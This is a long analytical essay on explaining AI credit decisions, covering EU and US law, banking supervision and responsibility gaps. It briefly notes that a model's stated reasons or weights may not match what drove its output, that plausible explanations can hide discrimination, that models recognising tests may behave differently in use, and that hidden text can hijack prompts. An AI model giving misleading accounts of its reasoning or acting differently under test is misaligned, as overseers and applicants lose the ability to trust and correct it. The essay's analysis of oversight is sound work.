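The law is less clear when nobody can state the principles that a model applies. Dun & Bradstreet had a formula and did not want to reveal it, so the judges did not have to consider a company without one. Since complexity is no excuse, the natural conclusion is that a bank that cannot find an adequate explanation should not let the model make these decisions.

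### Trade secrets

As a rule, Austrian law excluded access when it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see.

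This prevents the company from deciding for itself what to keep secret, but it may leave the applicant relying on someone else to check the explanation. A judge might examine other customers' scores without showing them to CK, and would then have to notice any inconsistency on her behalf. She is also unlikely to receive everything. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that courts in several EU cases have concluded that people do not need enough information to recalculate their scores.

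### When a score is itself a decision

The right in Article 15(1)(h) is strongest for decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, meaning those that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company that only supplies a score can argue that it makes no decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument after a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ. The agency told her the score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its business partners made the actual decisions.

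In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers with low scores in almost all cases. Under a narrower reading of "automated decision", the agency would have had the information OQ needed for an explanation but no duty to disclose it, and the lender would generally not have had that information.

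The furniture maker's case is different because her bank both produces the draft and makes the decision, with a loan officer in between. If the officer signs nearly every draft without reading it, a court could reasonably treat the decision as automated. If he checks the accounts and often overrules the model, the decision probably falls outside Article 22, and the furniture maker may lose this right to an explanation. Better human review could therefore weaken her claim. The other two provisions largely avoid this problem because they also cover decisions in which people play a real part.

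### Three provisions compared

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | A person whose data the system processes | A consumer applying for credit | A person affected by a decision that uses a high-risk AI system |
| Part played by automation | It makes the decision, or produces a score on which the decision-maker draws strongly | The credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The deployer bases the decision on the system's output |
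| What the organisation must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must explain | Whoever controls the processing | The lender | The deployer |

Article 18(8) has applied since 20 November 2026, through the national laws that carry out the directive. Górski considers its scope clearer than the GDPR's, because it covers any assessment that involves automated processing, but he thinks its content is still vague. A lender might offer anything from a statement that it used AI to a full set of equations as an explanation of the "logic". Because the wording resembles the GDPR's, courts will probably take guidance from the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

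Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so Górski concludes that it does not cover consumer credit scoring. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues more generally that Article 86 adds little protection now that the SCHUFA ruling has widened the GDPR. That is plausible for credit scores, but less so for other decisions. If a manager carefully reviews an AI system's shortlist and rejects a job applicant, the decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR but within Article 86. MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* finds Article 86 too weak as worded and suggests that courts read it together with the rights to good administration and an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

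It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026, but most duties concerning high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, under remedies, which suggests that it may already apply. A deployer could argue that a right tied to high-risk systems makes little sense before the main rules for those systems take effect.

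These laws may not help the furniture maker. The GDPR protects people rather than companies, the directive protects consumers, and the AI Act's credit-scoring category concerns individuals. If she trades in her own name, the GDPR should cover the figures about her business. If her firm is a company, she can probably use the GDPR only for data about herself, such as her personal credit record.

She would have a better claim in the United States. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific main reasons or explains how to obtain them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a required score is not enough. The duty also covers business loans, with somewhat different rules. It remains in force, and regulators cannot remove it by withdrawing their guidance, since it comes from a statute. However, the lender does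 not have to describe the model or tell her what change would have led to approval.

### The nearest change that would have passed

A statement of what would have changed the result is a counterfactual explanation. For a model f and an input x, it is the nearest changed input x′ for which the output differs:

f(x′) ≠ f(x), with the distance between x and x′ as small as possible

Suppose the bank used a simple formula instead of a language model, with amounts in units of €10,000 and approval at 20 or above:

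score = 2 × turnover − 3 × debt

With a turnover of €160,000 and a debt of €50,000, the furniture maker would score 2 × 16 − 3 × 5 = 17, so the bank would refuse her. A score of 20 would have been enough, and she would have reached it with either a debt of €40,000 (32 − 12) or a turnover of €175,000 (35 − 15).

Which change is nearer depends on how the bank measures distance. Cutting the debt is the smaller change in euros (10,000 instead of 15,000), but raising turnover is the smaller change in percentage terms (about 9 percent instead of 20). If she can change both and the bank measures distance in a straight line on a graph of turnover against debt, the nearest solution raises turnover by about €4,620 and cuts debt by about €6,930. All of these statements are true of the formula. The bank should choose one that she can act on, and may have to ask her which that is.

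These explanations would all mislead her if the bank had misread the accounts and the €160,000 were only one quarter's turnover. With the true annual figure of €640,000, she would score 128 − 15 = 113, far above the threshold. If the bank told her only to reduce her debt, she might repay €10,000 unnecessarily. She therefore also needs to see the figures the bank used. In CK's case, the CJEU pointed out that Article 15 gives people access to their personal data so that they can check its accuracy, separately from the right to an explanation.

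### When the input is a text

The definition works for a formula with two inputs, but it is hard to apply to a language model, partly because distance between texts has no agreed meaning. Changing "160,000" to "760,000" alters one character, while adding a polite sentence alters dozens. Software can estimate how similar two texts are in meaning, but which changed application counts as nearest will depend on the program.

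A model's output can also vary between runs on the same input. The bank could instead look for the smallest change to the input that brings the refusal rate below half. This is sensible, but it requires many runs for every change the bank tries.

Suppose the model refuses a loan application that contains "sales fell in winter" but approves it when the sentence reads "sales followed their usual seasonal pattern". A letter telling the applicant that different wording would have led to approval would be true and might help her next time. But it wouldn't justify the refusal, because the choice of words doesn't affect whether she can repay. The effect of the wording would be a good reason to review the decision.

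The bank can reduce these problems by changing one fact at a time and testing several wordings of each version. Five wordings, run twenty times each, would make a hundred runs per version. If correcting the sales figure lowered the refusal rate from 85 to 5 percent, with similar results for every wording, the bank could fairly attribute the difference to the figure. This method also fits the CJEU's suggestion, which concerned changes in personal data. But the bank would miss any influence it had not thought to test, such as the applicant's spelling.

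### The moral case for a right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the right without relying on any particular law. She bases it on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to institutions and further them there.

1. People have a strong interest in being able to advocate for themselves in institutions that have power over their lives.
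2. To plan ahead, they need to know what rules those institutions apply.
3. To correct mistakes and hold someone to account afterwards, they need to know how the institutions applied the rules to them.
4. Institutions can usually provide this information at a reasonable cost.
5. So people have a right to it.

By this argument, a good audit could not fully replace an explanation, because even if a supervisor protected her perfectly, the furniture maker still could not speak up for herself. The argument also implies that explanations should be practical, since she needs the bank's rules and reasons more than an account of what its model computed.

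The fourth step is the most doubtful for language models. If nobody can state the rules that a model follows, the bank might have to use a simpler system to respect the right. If that system predicted repayment slightly less well, some creditworthy applicants would be refused loans so that all applicants could have explanations. Vredenburgh's argument gives a strong reason to accept a limited loss of accuracy, and the limit should depend on what is at stake.

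Another worry is that a right to self-advocacy mostly helps people with the time and confidence to use it. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, partly answers this. BEUC considers the right essential for accountability and redress, and a way to correct the imbalance of power and information between companies and consumers. An explanation given to one person may also help a consumer organisation recognise a mistake that affected many others.

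### Showing that a decision was wrong

To support self-advocacy of this kind, an explanation should help people show that a decision was mistaken. Common explanation methods do this poorly, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They distinguish *recourse*, where an applicant accepts the decision and asks what to change, from *contestation*, where she claims that the decision was wrong when the bank made it.

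For systems with fixed lists of inputs, researchers have proved a limit on what can be learned from counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a decision nearly always stays the same. When one of these methods produces something that looks unreasonable, it can show at most that the model makes an error on some similar input. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved an almost identical firm with €1,000 less debt. If two such similar firms should receive the same decision, the bank has made a mistake. But the mistake may be approving the other firm, in which case the refusal was correct.

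Freiesleben and colleagues describe stronger evidence for overturning a decision. An applicant might show that the bank used a wrong figure and that the correct one reverses the result. She might provide relevant information that the system did not consider, such as a large signed order. Or she might learn that equally good models give different results for her.

Suppose the bank trains 20 models in the same way and they predict equally well, but 13 refuse her and 7 approve her. By the bank's standard for acceptable risk, her data justify only one answer. Either the 7 approvals or the 13 refusals are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 35 percent chance of being wrong about her.

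A bank cannot train 20 large language models for this purpose, but it can run one model 20 times and apply similar reasoning. If the model refuses the same application 17 times and approves it 3 times, at least 3 of the answers are wrong. The bank would learn less if all 20 answers agreed, because the model might have misread the same figure every time.

Explanations can still help someone contest a decision. An applicant who is told "With sales of 640,000, we would have approved you" can show that the refusal was wrong if her accounts prove that her sales were 640,000, though the explanation alone is not enough. Freiesleben and colleagues would agree, since a wrong figure is one of their grounds for reversal.

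They also think the GDPR arguably entitles people to the evidence they need to contest a decision, including a limited number of test queries to the model. This goes further than the rights to see one's data and express one's view, which the regulation states explicitly. They acknowledge that providing this evidence could be costly and might expose business secrets. But they argue that the right to contest a decision may become meaningless without it, and that organisations unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. A bank could limit the cost by running a few queries for the applicant and sending her the results.

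### Explanation or justification

Different areas of law require different things of an explanation. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives separate requirements for areas including data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of company managers. A single explanation may therefore not satisfy all of them.

Górski thinks that technical explanations help applicants so little that a right to receive them is a "regulatory fiction", which lets companies formally comply with the law without helping anyone. A lender might tell an applicant that his age contributed 40 percent towards the refusal, without telling him what he can do about it. Or it might disclose that income generally accounts for half the score, when credit history decided his case. Górski cites earlier work in which people shown such explanations were unsure how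 to interpret them.

He proposes that lenders give a *justification* consisting of the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from them to the decision. Like Zerilli and co-authors, he points to judges, who must give reasons but not an account of what happened in their brains. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling already addresses part of his complaint, since it excludes a bare formula as an explanation. His proposal would go further by requiring lenders to defend their decisions.

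A bank can justify a refusal with reasons that had nothing to do with it. Some of the models that Agarwal and colleagues tested refused more applications from minority neighbourhoods. A bank using one of them could cite weak cash flow in every refusal letter, perhaps with good arguments, and an applicant who disputed her cash flow would never learn that her address had mattered. Górski suggests that language models might eventually write the justifications, with logical rules to keep them accurate. Such rules could catch a false figure, but they would not show whether the stated reason had influenced the decision.

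The bank should therefore test its stated reasons against the model, as it did with the sales figure. A justification is useful even if the test fails. If staff cannot defend the refusal using the correct facts, they should withdraw it, whether or not anyone finds out why the model produced it.

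## What regulators ask to have explained

Once the bank has corrected the sales figure and withdrawn its refusal, the furniture maker has what she needed. The authority that supervises the bank still wants to know how many other firms the bank refused because of the same mistake, and why nobody at the bank noticed it before she complained.

Suppose the bank handles 20,000 applications a year, and in 2 percent of them the model mistakes one quarter's sales for the whole year's. That affects 400 firms, and perhaps ten of them complain. If the model instead mistakes annual sales for a quarter's and multiplies them by four, the bank will lend to firms that cannot repay, and none of those firms will ask for an explanation, because the mistake is in their favour.

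A supervisor therefore has to ask whether the system is sound, meaning that it does what the bank uses it for across all the kinds of case it handles, and whether the bank governs it well enough to notice and correct a fault. Banking supervisors have asked such questions about statistical models for more than twenty years, but language models now make their rules harder to apply.

### Rules that presuppose an explanation

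*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the institute at the Bank for International Settlements that advises financial supervisors, compares guidelines from five countries on model risk. This is roughly the risk that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability, but banks could hardly follow any of them without it. Under the guidelines, directors should understand a model well enough to challenge it, and developers have to write down its theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. Validators who did not build the model must judge whether its design makes sense, and the staff who use it should be able to question its assumptions when a result looks odd.

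All of this is manageable for a formula such as 2 × turnover − 3 × debt. A validator can ask why debt counts for more than turnover and check the answer against past loans. Nobody can write down the equivalent logic of a language model, because it comes from training rather than from a person's choices.

The guidelines also tell banks to examine risky models more closely, and they count complexity as a risk factor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, because the rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

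Buying a model makes compliance harder. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. National guidelines deal with this differently. The US guidelines of 2011 let banks rely more on testing how the model responds to changed inputs and comparing it with other models. Japan's let banks validate a model using the best available information. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that does not fully understand a bought model must treat it as unfit for purpose, which, read strictly, would rule out every large language model.

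### Weaknesses of the available techniques

A bank might try to satisfy these rules with techniques such as SHAP, LIME or counterfactual explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of such techniques. The table illustrates them with invented examples from the furniture maker's bank.

| Weakness | What it could look like at the bank |
|---|---|
| The explanation may not match the model's actual decision | The tool names cash flow, but the misread sales figure decided the case |
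| A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation | Rounding one invoice moves debt from the main reason to the fifth |
| An explanation may not hold for a wider population | A pattern found among builders fails for shops |
| No accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete | Two tools give different reasons, and staff cannot tell which is right |
| A misleading explanation can look plausible | A model that discriminates comes with innocent-looking reasons |

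The lack of an accepted measure of how good an explanation is may be the most serious weakness for a supervisor. An applicant can sometimes check the reason she is given against her own accounts, but a supervisor who receives a thousand explanations needs a way to grade them. Staff can partly compensate by testing the stated reasons against the model, as the bank did with the sales figure.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish *global* explanations, which describe how a model behaves in general, from *local* ones, which identify what drove a particular output. They expect regulators to care more about global explanations and customers about local ones. That seems broadly right, but a supervisor can also learn about the whole system from a sample of local explanations, for example by finding that 30 of 200 randomly chosen refusals depended on a misread figure.

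### Giving up some explanation for better performance

Strict explainability rules could stop banks from using models that predict better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors first ask a bank to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing the two in various scenarios. A supervisor might then allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard, provided its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better".

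This condition is hard to meet. Suppose a simple model misjudges 60 of 1,000 applications, and a complex one misjudges 45 of another 1,000. Luck could easily produce that difference. If the same error rates appeared in two samples of 10,000, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. Even then, the bank should compare the models separately for groups such as seasonal businesses, and it would still have no repayment records for the firms it refused.

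In return for the exemption, the bank would have to accept safeguards, which could include frequent tests of whether the model gives consistent results, continuous monitoring, better control of data and more human oversight. A "circuit breaker" would stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. For example, if refusals jumped from 30 to 45 percent within a week, staff could take over until someone found out why.

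Tighter limits would apply to models that calculate a bank's required capital, the money of its own that it must have to absorb losses. Supervisors might allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a high minimum for the result. If the minimum were 80 percent of the standard method's result, a bank whose requirement is 100 million by that method would need at least 80 million, even if its own model calculated 60 million.

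The proposal is sensible for risks that fall on the bank, because safeguards and capital can offset them. It does less for the furniture maker, because a model's higher average accuracy does not help her if it wrongly refused her. A supervisor can relax its own standard but cannot waive an applicant's legal right to an explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recognise that banks owe customers simple explanations and a way to complain, and that poor explainability would make both harder to provide too. They think it may also confine language models to low-risk work.

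### The American guidance of April 2026

In the United States, by contrast, the three main federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced the 2011 guidelines on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

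For other models, a bank should still check whether the design is sound. Where theoretical analysis is impractical, the bank may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

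The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records that the agency also withdrew its own handbook on the subject. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the handbook defined AI explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand an AI system's processes and results. Examiners using it were to ask whether a model was explainable enough for its particular use, and the withdrawal removed that question from their written guidance.

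The exclusion is only partial when a bank combines models. Suppose a language model misreads an applicant's accounts and passes the wrong sales figure to a conventional credit-scoring model. The guidance still covers the scoring model, whose risk depends partly on the quality of its inputs. An examiner who checked those inputs could find the error without asking for an explanation of the language model. If the language model drafts the refusal by itself, the guidance doesn't provide for a check like this.

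The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* welcomes the removal of rules that did not fit language models but objects that nothing replaced them. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests these systems and who challenges the results. A second American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the exclusion as a sign that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, not as a retreat from oversight.

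### What American supervisors did next

By June, as predicted, regulators had begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk categories for examiners to use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The federal regulators had also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

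On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what US law calls artificial intelligence, and the term does not imply that the systems surpass people. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic AI, so it covers much of what the April guidance left out. The uses it names include credit decisions.

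The OCC's framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure. A simple program that can start payments might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Explainability is one of nine factors that a bank may consider when it rates a use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Others include the effect on customers and whether anyone can reverse the decision. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

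It is reasonable to rate systems by their consequences, because an opaque model that suggests headings for a newsletter can do little damage. But the furniture maker's bank could describe its model as a drafting aid and give it a low rating. To judge whether that rating is fair, an examiner would need to know how often loan officers change the drafts and how long they spend on each.

### Canada's guideline

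Canada regulates language models under its general rules. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises federally regulated banks and insurers. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to models of every kind and, as OSFI's *Backgrounder* notes, prohibits none.

An earlier version of OSFI's reform made explainability one of three main principles, alongside soundness and accountability, according to Mondaq's *OSFI announces proposed revisions to Guideline E-23 on model risk management*. The final text instead includes it in several stages of a model's life. Institutions had asked for more guidance on explainability during the consultation, and OSFI added some, according to the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*.

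Before the furniture maker's bank adopted a model under these rules, the model's owner would consider how much explainability loan decisions require and whether a black box needs other controls. That level can depend on the model's purpose, how independently it operates, legal requirements and its effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers would then assess whether the outputs are explainable enough for that use. At deployment, the bank would check the requirements again and give the explanations to the people who need them. It could approve a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensated for them or if the people responsible justified using it.

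The bank would also have to track new versions from an outside provider and review the model after significant changes. These requirements partly address Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' concern that existing rules do not make clear what counts as a change in an AI model.

| | US guidance, April 2026 | OCC framework, November 2026 | Canada's E-23, from May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Banks, mainly the largest | OCC examiners | Federally regulated banks, insurers and similar institutions |
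| Language models | Excluded | Main subject, with agents | Included with all other models |
| Role of explainability | Interpretability measures are one way to check a design | One factor in rating a use | The institution sets a level for each use, and reviewers assess it |

OSFI does not specify how much explainability is enough for a loan refusal. A bank could choose an easy standard and meet it, much as it could choose a convenient purpose under explanatory pragmatism. OSFI's approach improves on the American one because the bank has to put its standard in writing, so a supervisor can reject it as too low before anything goes wrong.

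### Hsu's case for actionability

Michael Hsu, who led the OCC from May 2021 to February 2025, thinks supervisors should stop asking banks to interpret language models. He argues roughly as follows in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*.

1. Supervisors value interpretable models because staff can find out what went wrong and fix it, and this makes trust possible.
2. At present, nobody can interpret a large language model in a way that reliably shows how to fix it.
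3. Banks put language models into larger systems with databases, filters and other tools, so the model is only one possible source of a failure.
4. If staff can observe enough of what such a system does, they can trace failures and correct them without interpreting the model.
5. So supervisors should require enough observation to allow correction, and should not require interpretability.

Hsu's main example is a money laundering investigation. A bank could ask a model whether a transaction is suspicious and get a single answer that is hard to check. He would split the task into ten prompts written by the bank's compliance staff. The first gives the model its role and the rules it must follow and cite. The second asks for a summary of the transaction in the bank's format. The third has the model mark each item on a list of warning signs as true or false and check the sanctions list and press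 reports.

In response to the fourth prompt, the model gives a risk score from 0 to 100, with the five main factors and their percentage weights. It then looks for unusual patterns among linked customers and devices, ranks possible innocent and criminal explanations, and lists missing information about the customer. For the last three prompts, it writes an account, checks it for required details, and recommends whether to file a report with the authorities, file nothing or pass the case to someone senior.

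If the model misses a name on the sanctions list, a reviewer can see that the third step failed and rewrite that prompt or replace the step with an ordinary database search. The same design would have helped the furniture maker, without anyone needing to understand the network. One prompt could extract each sales figure and the period it covers, and a simple program could stop the process if the period was not a year.

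The third premise is correct and often overlooked, and the first explains well why supervisors want explanations. The fourth premise is the weak one, because it assumes that failures leave visible evidence at some step.

### Failures that no single step reveals

Hsu also recommends reading the model's chain of thought, though he accepts that it may not match what the model computed. The fourth prompt has the same problem. A model asked for five factors with percentage weights will supply them, but its chain of thought doesn't guarantee that the weights are accurate. If the model gives cash deposits a weight of 40 percent, staff should remove the deposits from the file and see whether the score falls. Otherwise, a reviewer might correct a step because of reasons that had no effect on the score.

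A fault in the model can also affect many steps without looking like a mistake in any of them. Suppose five of the warning signs require judgement, and the bank escalates a case to a senior investigator if the model marks at least three of them as true. The model marks each sign as true 20 percent of the time for most customers, but 30 percent of the time for customers with foreign-sounding names. If the judgements are independent, the bank will escalate about 6 percent of cases in the first group and 16 percent in the second. Someone reviewing a single file could find every judgement defensible, even though the bank would escalate cases in the second group nearly three times as often.

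Hsu could partly reply that records of every step make it easy to compare thousands of cases, and that the bank could remove names before the third prompt. This would be a real correction without interpretation. But the model might infer the same thing from an address or a payment abroad, and staff would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

Long chains also need accurate steps. If each of ten steps is right 98 percent of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 82 percent of the time. Checks between steps can raise that figure, but they take staff time. Hsu concedes that chains can become fragile as they grow, and that text hidden in a document can hijack a prompt. In systems with several agents, the record of what each one did may be incomplete.

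Banks can correct many failures without interpreting their language models, so his argument justifies removing a general requirement to interpret them, but not ignoring evidence from inside a model when it is available.

### Monitoring from the inside

The Barclays analysts Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater want banks to examine the internal workings of language models. In the first version of *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), they contrast mechanistic interpretability with *behavioural* methods, which change the input and watch the output. Behavioural methods can reveal bias and weak performance, but they provide little insight into a model's internal structure. Tatsat and Shater argue that finance needs more than behavioural methods for trust and accountability, and they suggest using features extracted from a model's activations to correct bias, steer the model or find errors.

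A later version of *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) presents mechanistic interpretability as a way to identify and locate changes in a model's computational mechanisms. That could be useful after an update. Suppose a bank runs 500 past applications through the old and new versions of an open-weight model and gets the same decisions. If features connected with neighbourhoods contribute much more to the refusals in the new version, the bank has a warning it could not have got from the decisions alone, and can test applications that differ only in their address.

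The warning would still need that test, because features in two versions may not correspond neatly and an internal change can be harmless. A bank would have to measure how often such warnings precede real errors before replacing any ordinary testing with them. A bank that only receives text from a provider's servers cannot monitor the model's activations.

Hsu's approach is more practical for most banks today. The Barclays approach targets the kind of failure Hsu's handles worst, a fault in the model that spreads across steps. A bank with an open-weight model could use both, with internal monitoring to suggest where to look and a chain of recorded steps to show what happened in a given case.

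### What model providers have to disclose

A bank can describe its own prompts and tests, but it may know little about how the provider built the model. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models. Providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture and size, its training data and methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and test results. Providers must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.

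A voluntary code of practice includes a standard form for this information. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think it gives banks some of the information they lack about the models they buy. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. A bank could therefore have every parameter of a smaller open model but no official account of its development.

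Providers of models in the systemic-risk category must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, release summaries of their risk assessments and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Both state laws mainly address catastrophic harm, so an error such as a misread sales figure would not count as an incident under either.

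Almost all of this information describes how people made and tested a model, not how the model reaches an answer. The AI Act does ask providers to document the relevance of different parameters, where applicable. That is reasonable for a credit score with a dozen weights, but no provider could do it for a model with a trillion parameters.

### Documentation as a form of explanation

These documents explain why people built and released a system as they did, which no study of the network could settle. For example, if a provider released a model knowing that it often confused reporting periods, a supervisor would learn this from test reports and internal decisions. A supervisor can also hold a provider to its documentation, for instance by comparing a published safety framework with what the company later did. A model's stated reason for one refusal can't be used this way, because it doesn't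 commit anyone to anything.

Documentation can replace a technical explanation when a supervisor wants to know how well a model works under known conditions. For example, a supervisor can decide whether a bank may use a model to read firms' accounts if there is good evidence that the error rate is low for each type of firm and that someone checks the figures, and a diagram of the model's circuits would add little to that evidence.

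Documentation is a poor substitute for an explanation of the model when the tests it reports are in doubt. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in ordinary use, and more results from the same tests would not reveal this. An incident report records that something went wrong, but a developer who cannot find the cause cannot tell whether a repair will prevent the next failure. In both cases, evidence from inside the model could supply the missing information.

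Requiring documents also carries the risk that a bank or provider will complete every form without learning anything about its system. Supervisors could guard against this by asking for findings that might have turned out badly, such as how many sales figures the system misread last quarter, by type of firm, and what the bank did about each error. The provider has never seen how the bank's applications turned out, so the bank has to count the errors itself. It can start with the other 399 firms.

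## Responsibility for what an unexplained system does

Suppose the refusal cost the furniture maker an order worth €30,000, because she could not fill it without the new saw. The bank has since corrected the figure, but she wants to know who is responsible for her loss. The loan officer signed the letter, managers chose the system and set the officer's workload, and the provider built the model. The model itself misread the accounts, and nobody can say why it treated one quarter's sales as a whole year's. Whether this lack of explanation excuses any of these people depends partly on what she means by "responsible".

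### Cause, blame, reasons and compensation

A gust of wind can be responsible for a broken window, but only in the sense that it caused the damage. People are to blame for a harm if they brought it about by doing something wrong and have no good excuse. They are answerable for it if they owe reasons to those affected, and liable if the law makes them pay. A mother whose child kicks a ball through a neighbour's window may owe the neighbour an explanation and a new pane even if she did nothing wrong.

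| Sense | What it takes | What opacity changes |
|---|---|---|
| Being the cause | The outcome depended on what the person or thing did | Engineers may be unable to trace causes inside the model, though staff can test whether a given figure made the difference |
| Being to blame | Wrongdoing, with enough knowledge and control | Opacity may be an excuse, or choosing an opaque system may be the wrongdoing |
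| Being answerable | A duty to give reasons to the people affected | Whoever owes the reasons may not have them |
| Being liable | Whatever the law requires, sometimes without any fault | The victim may be unable to prove her case |

The cause of a mistake may lie outside the network. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) points out that an AI system involves "many things" as well as many people. His example is the crash of Lion Air flight 610, in which a faulty sensor may have given the aircraft's software false readings. If the bank's software had passed the model the wrong figure, the model's opacity would likewise have nothing to do with the mistake.

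### Matthias's argument

A responsibility gap is a harm that someone ought to answer for, though nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn create such gaps. Matthias thinks people know whom to hold responsible when the machine is an ordinary one. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns the house down, that person is at fault, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it. The operating manual (or common knowledge, for candles) transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the device will do.

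No manual can say in advance how a machine will behave if the machine learns its own behaviour. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own parameters since the sale. It learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works.

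His argument is roughly as follows.

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control the particular things that a learning machine does.
3. So neither the makers nor the users of such a machine are responsible for the harm it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible in their place.
5. So nobody is responsible.

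Matthias doesn't argue for the fourth step. Coeckelbergh assumes it because he thinks AI lacks the freedom and awareness that responsibility requires. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or deal with the gap in its morals and laws.

A language model fits the second premise less well than the lift does. The lift continues learning after the sale, but the bank's model keeps the same parameters until someone updates it, so the bank can test the version it will use. However, the bank cannot test every text an applicant might send, and nobody can tell from the model's parameters how it will behave. Matthias also considers opacity, calling neural networks black boxes whose contents people can only infer from their behaviour.

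### Foreseeing a kind of mistake

The first premise is true only if "foresee it" means foreseeing a harm of that kind. A driver who speeds past a school does not know whether a child will run into the road, or which one, but that doesn't excuse her, because she knows what kind of accident speeding causes and how to avoid it.

The bank is in a similar position. Managers who have tested the model can predict that it will misread about 400 reporting periods a year, but not which firms will be affected. A clerk who spent one minute comparing the sales figures in each of the 20,000 applications with the accounts would need about 333 hours a year. That is 50 minutes for each mistake caught, which is a small burden compared with a lost order.

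Matthias considers statistical knowledge of this sort and dismisses it in a footnote. He writes that knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. Such knowledge doesn't prevent a particular error, but people can be at fault for failing to take precautions, and they need error rates to decide which precautions to take.

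Another of Matthias's examples supports this: a program that checks for lung cancer in places without a pathologist. Its designers made false alarms more likely so that it would miss fewer cancers. Matthias thinks they can't justly be blamed for the false alarms if everyone knows the program's limits beforehand. He may be right, but only because they foresaw both kinds of error and chose the less dangerous one. They are still responsible for that decision, which was a good one.

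The objection applies only to failures that the managers could have predicted specifically enough to act on. "The model will sometimes make mistakes" is a very safe prediction but too general to guide anyone, whereas "the model confuses quarters with years" suggests a specific check. If the model failed in a way that no test, complaint or published report had suggested, the managers could fairly say that they had not foreseen it in any useful sense.

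### Choosing to use the system

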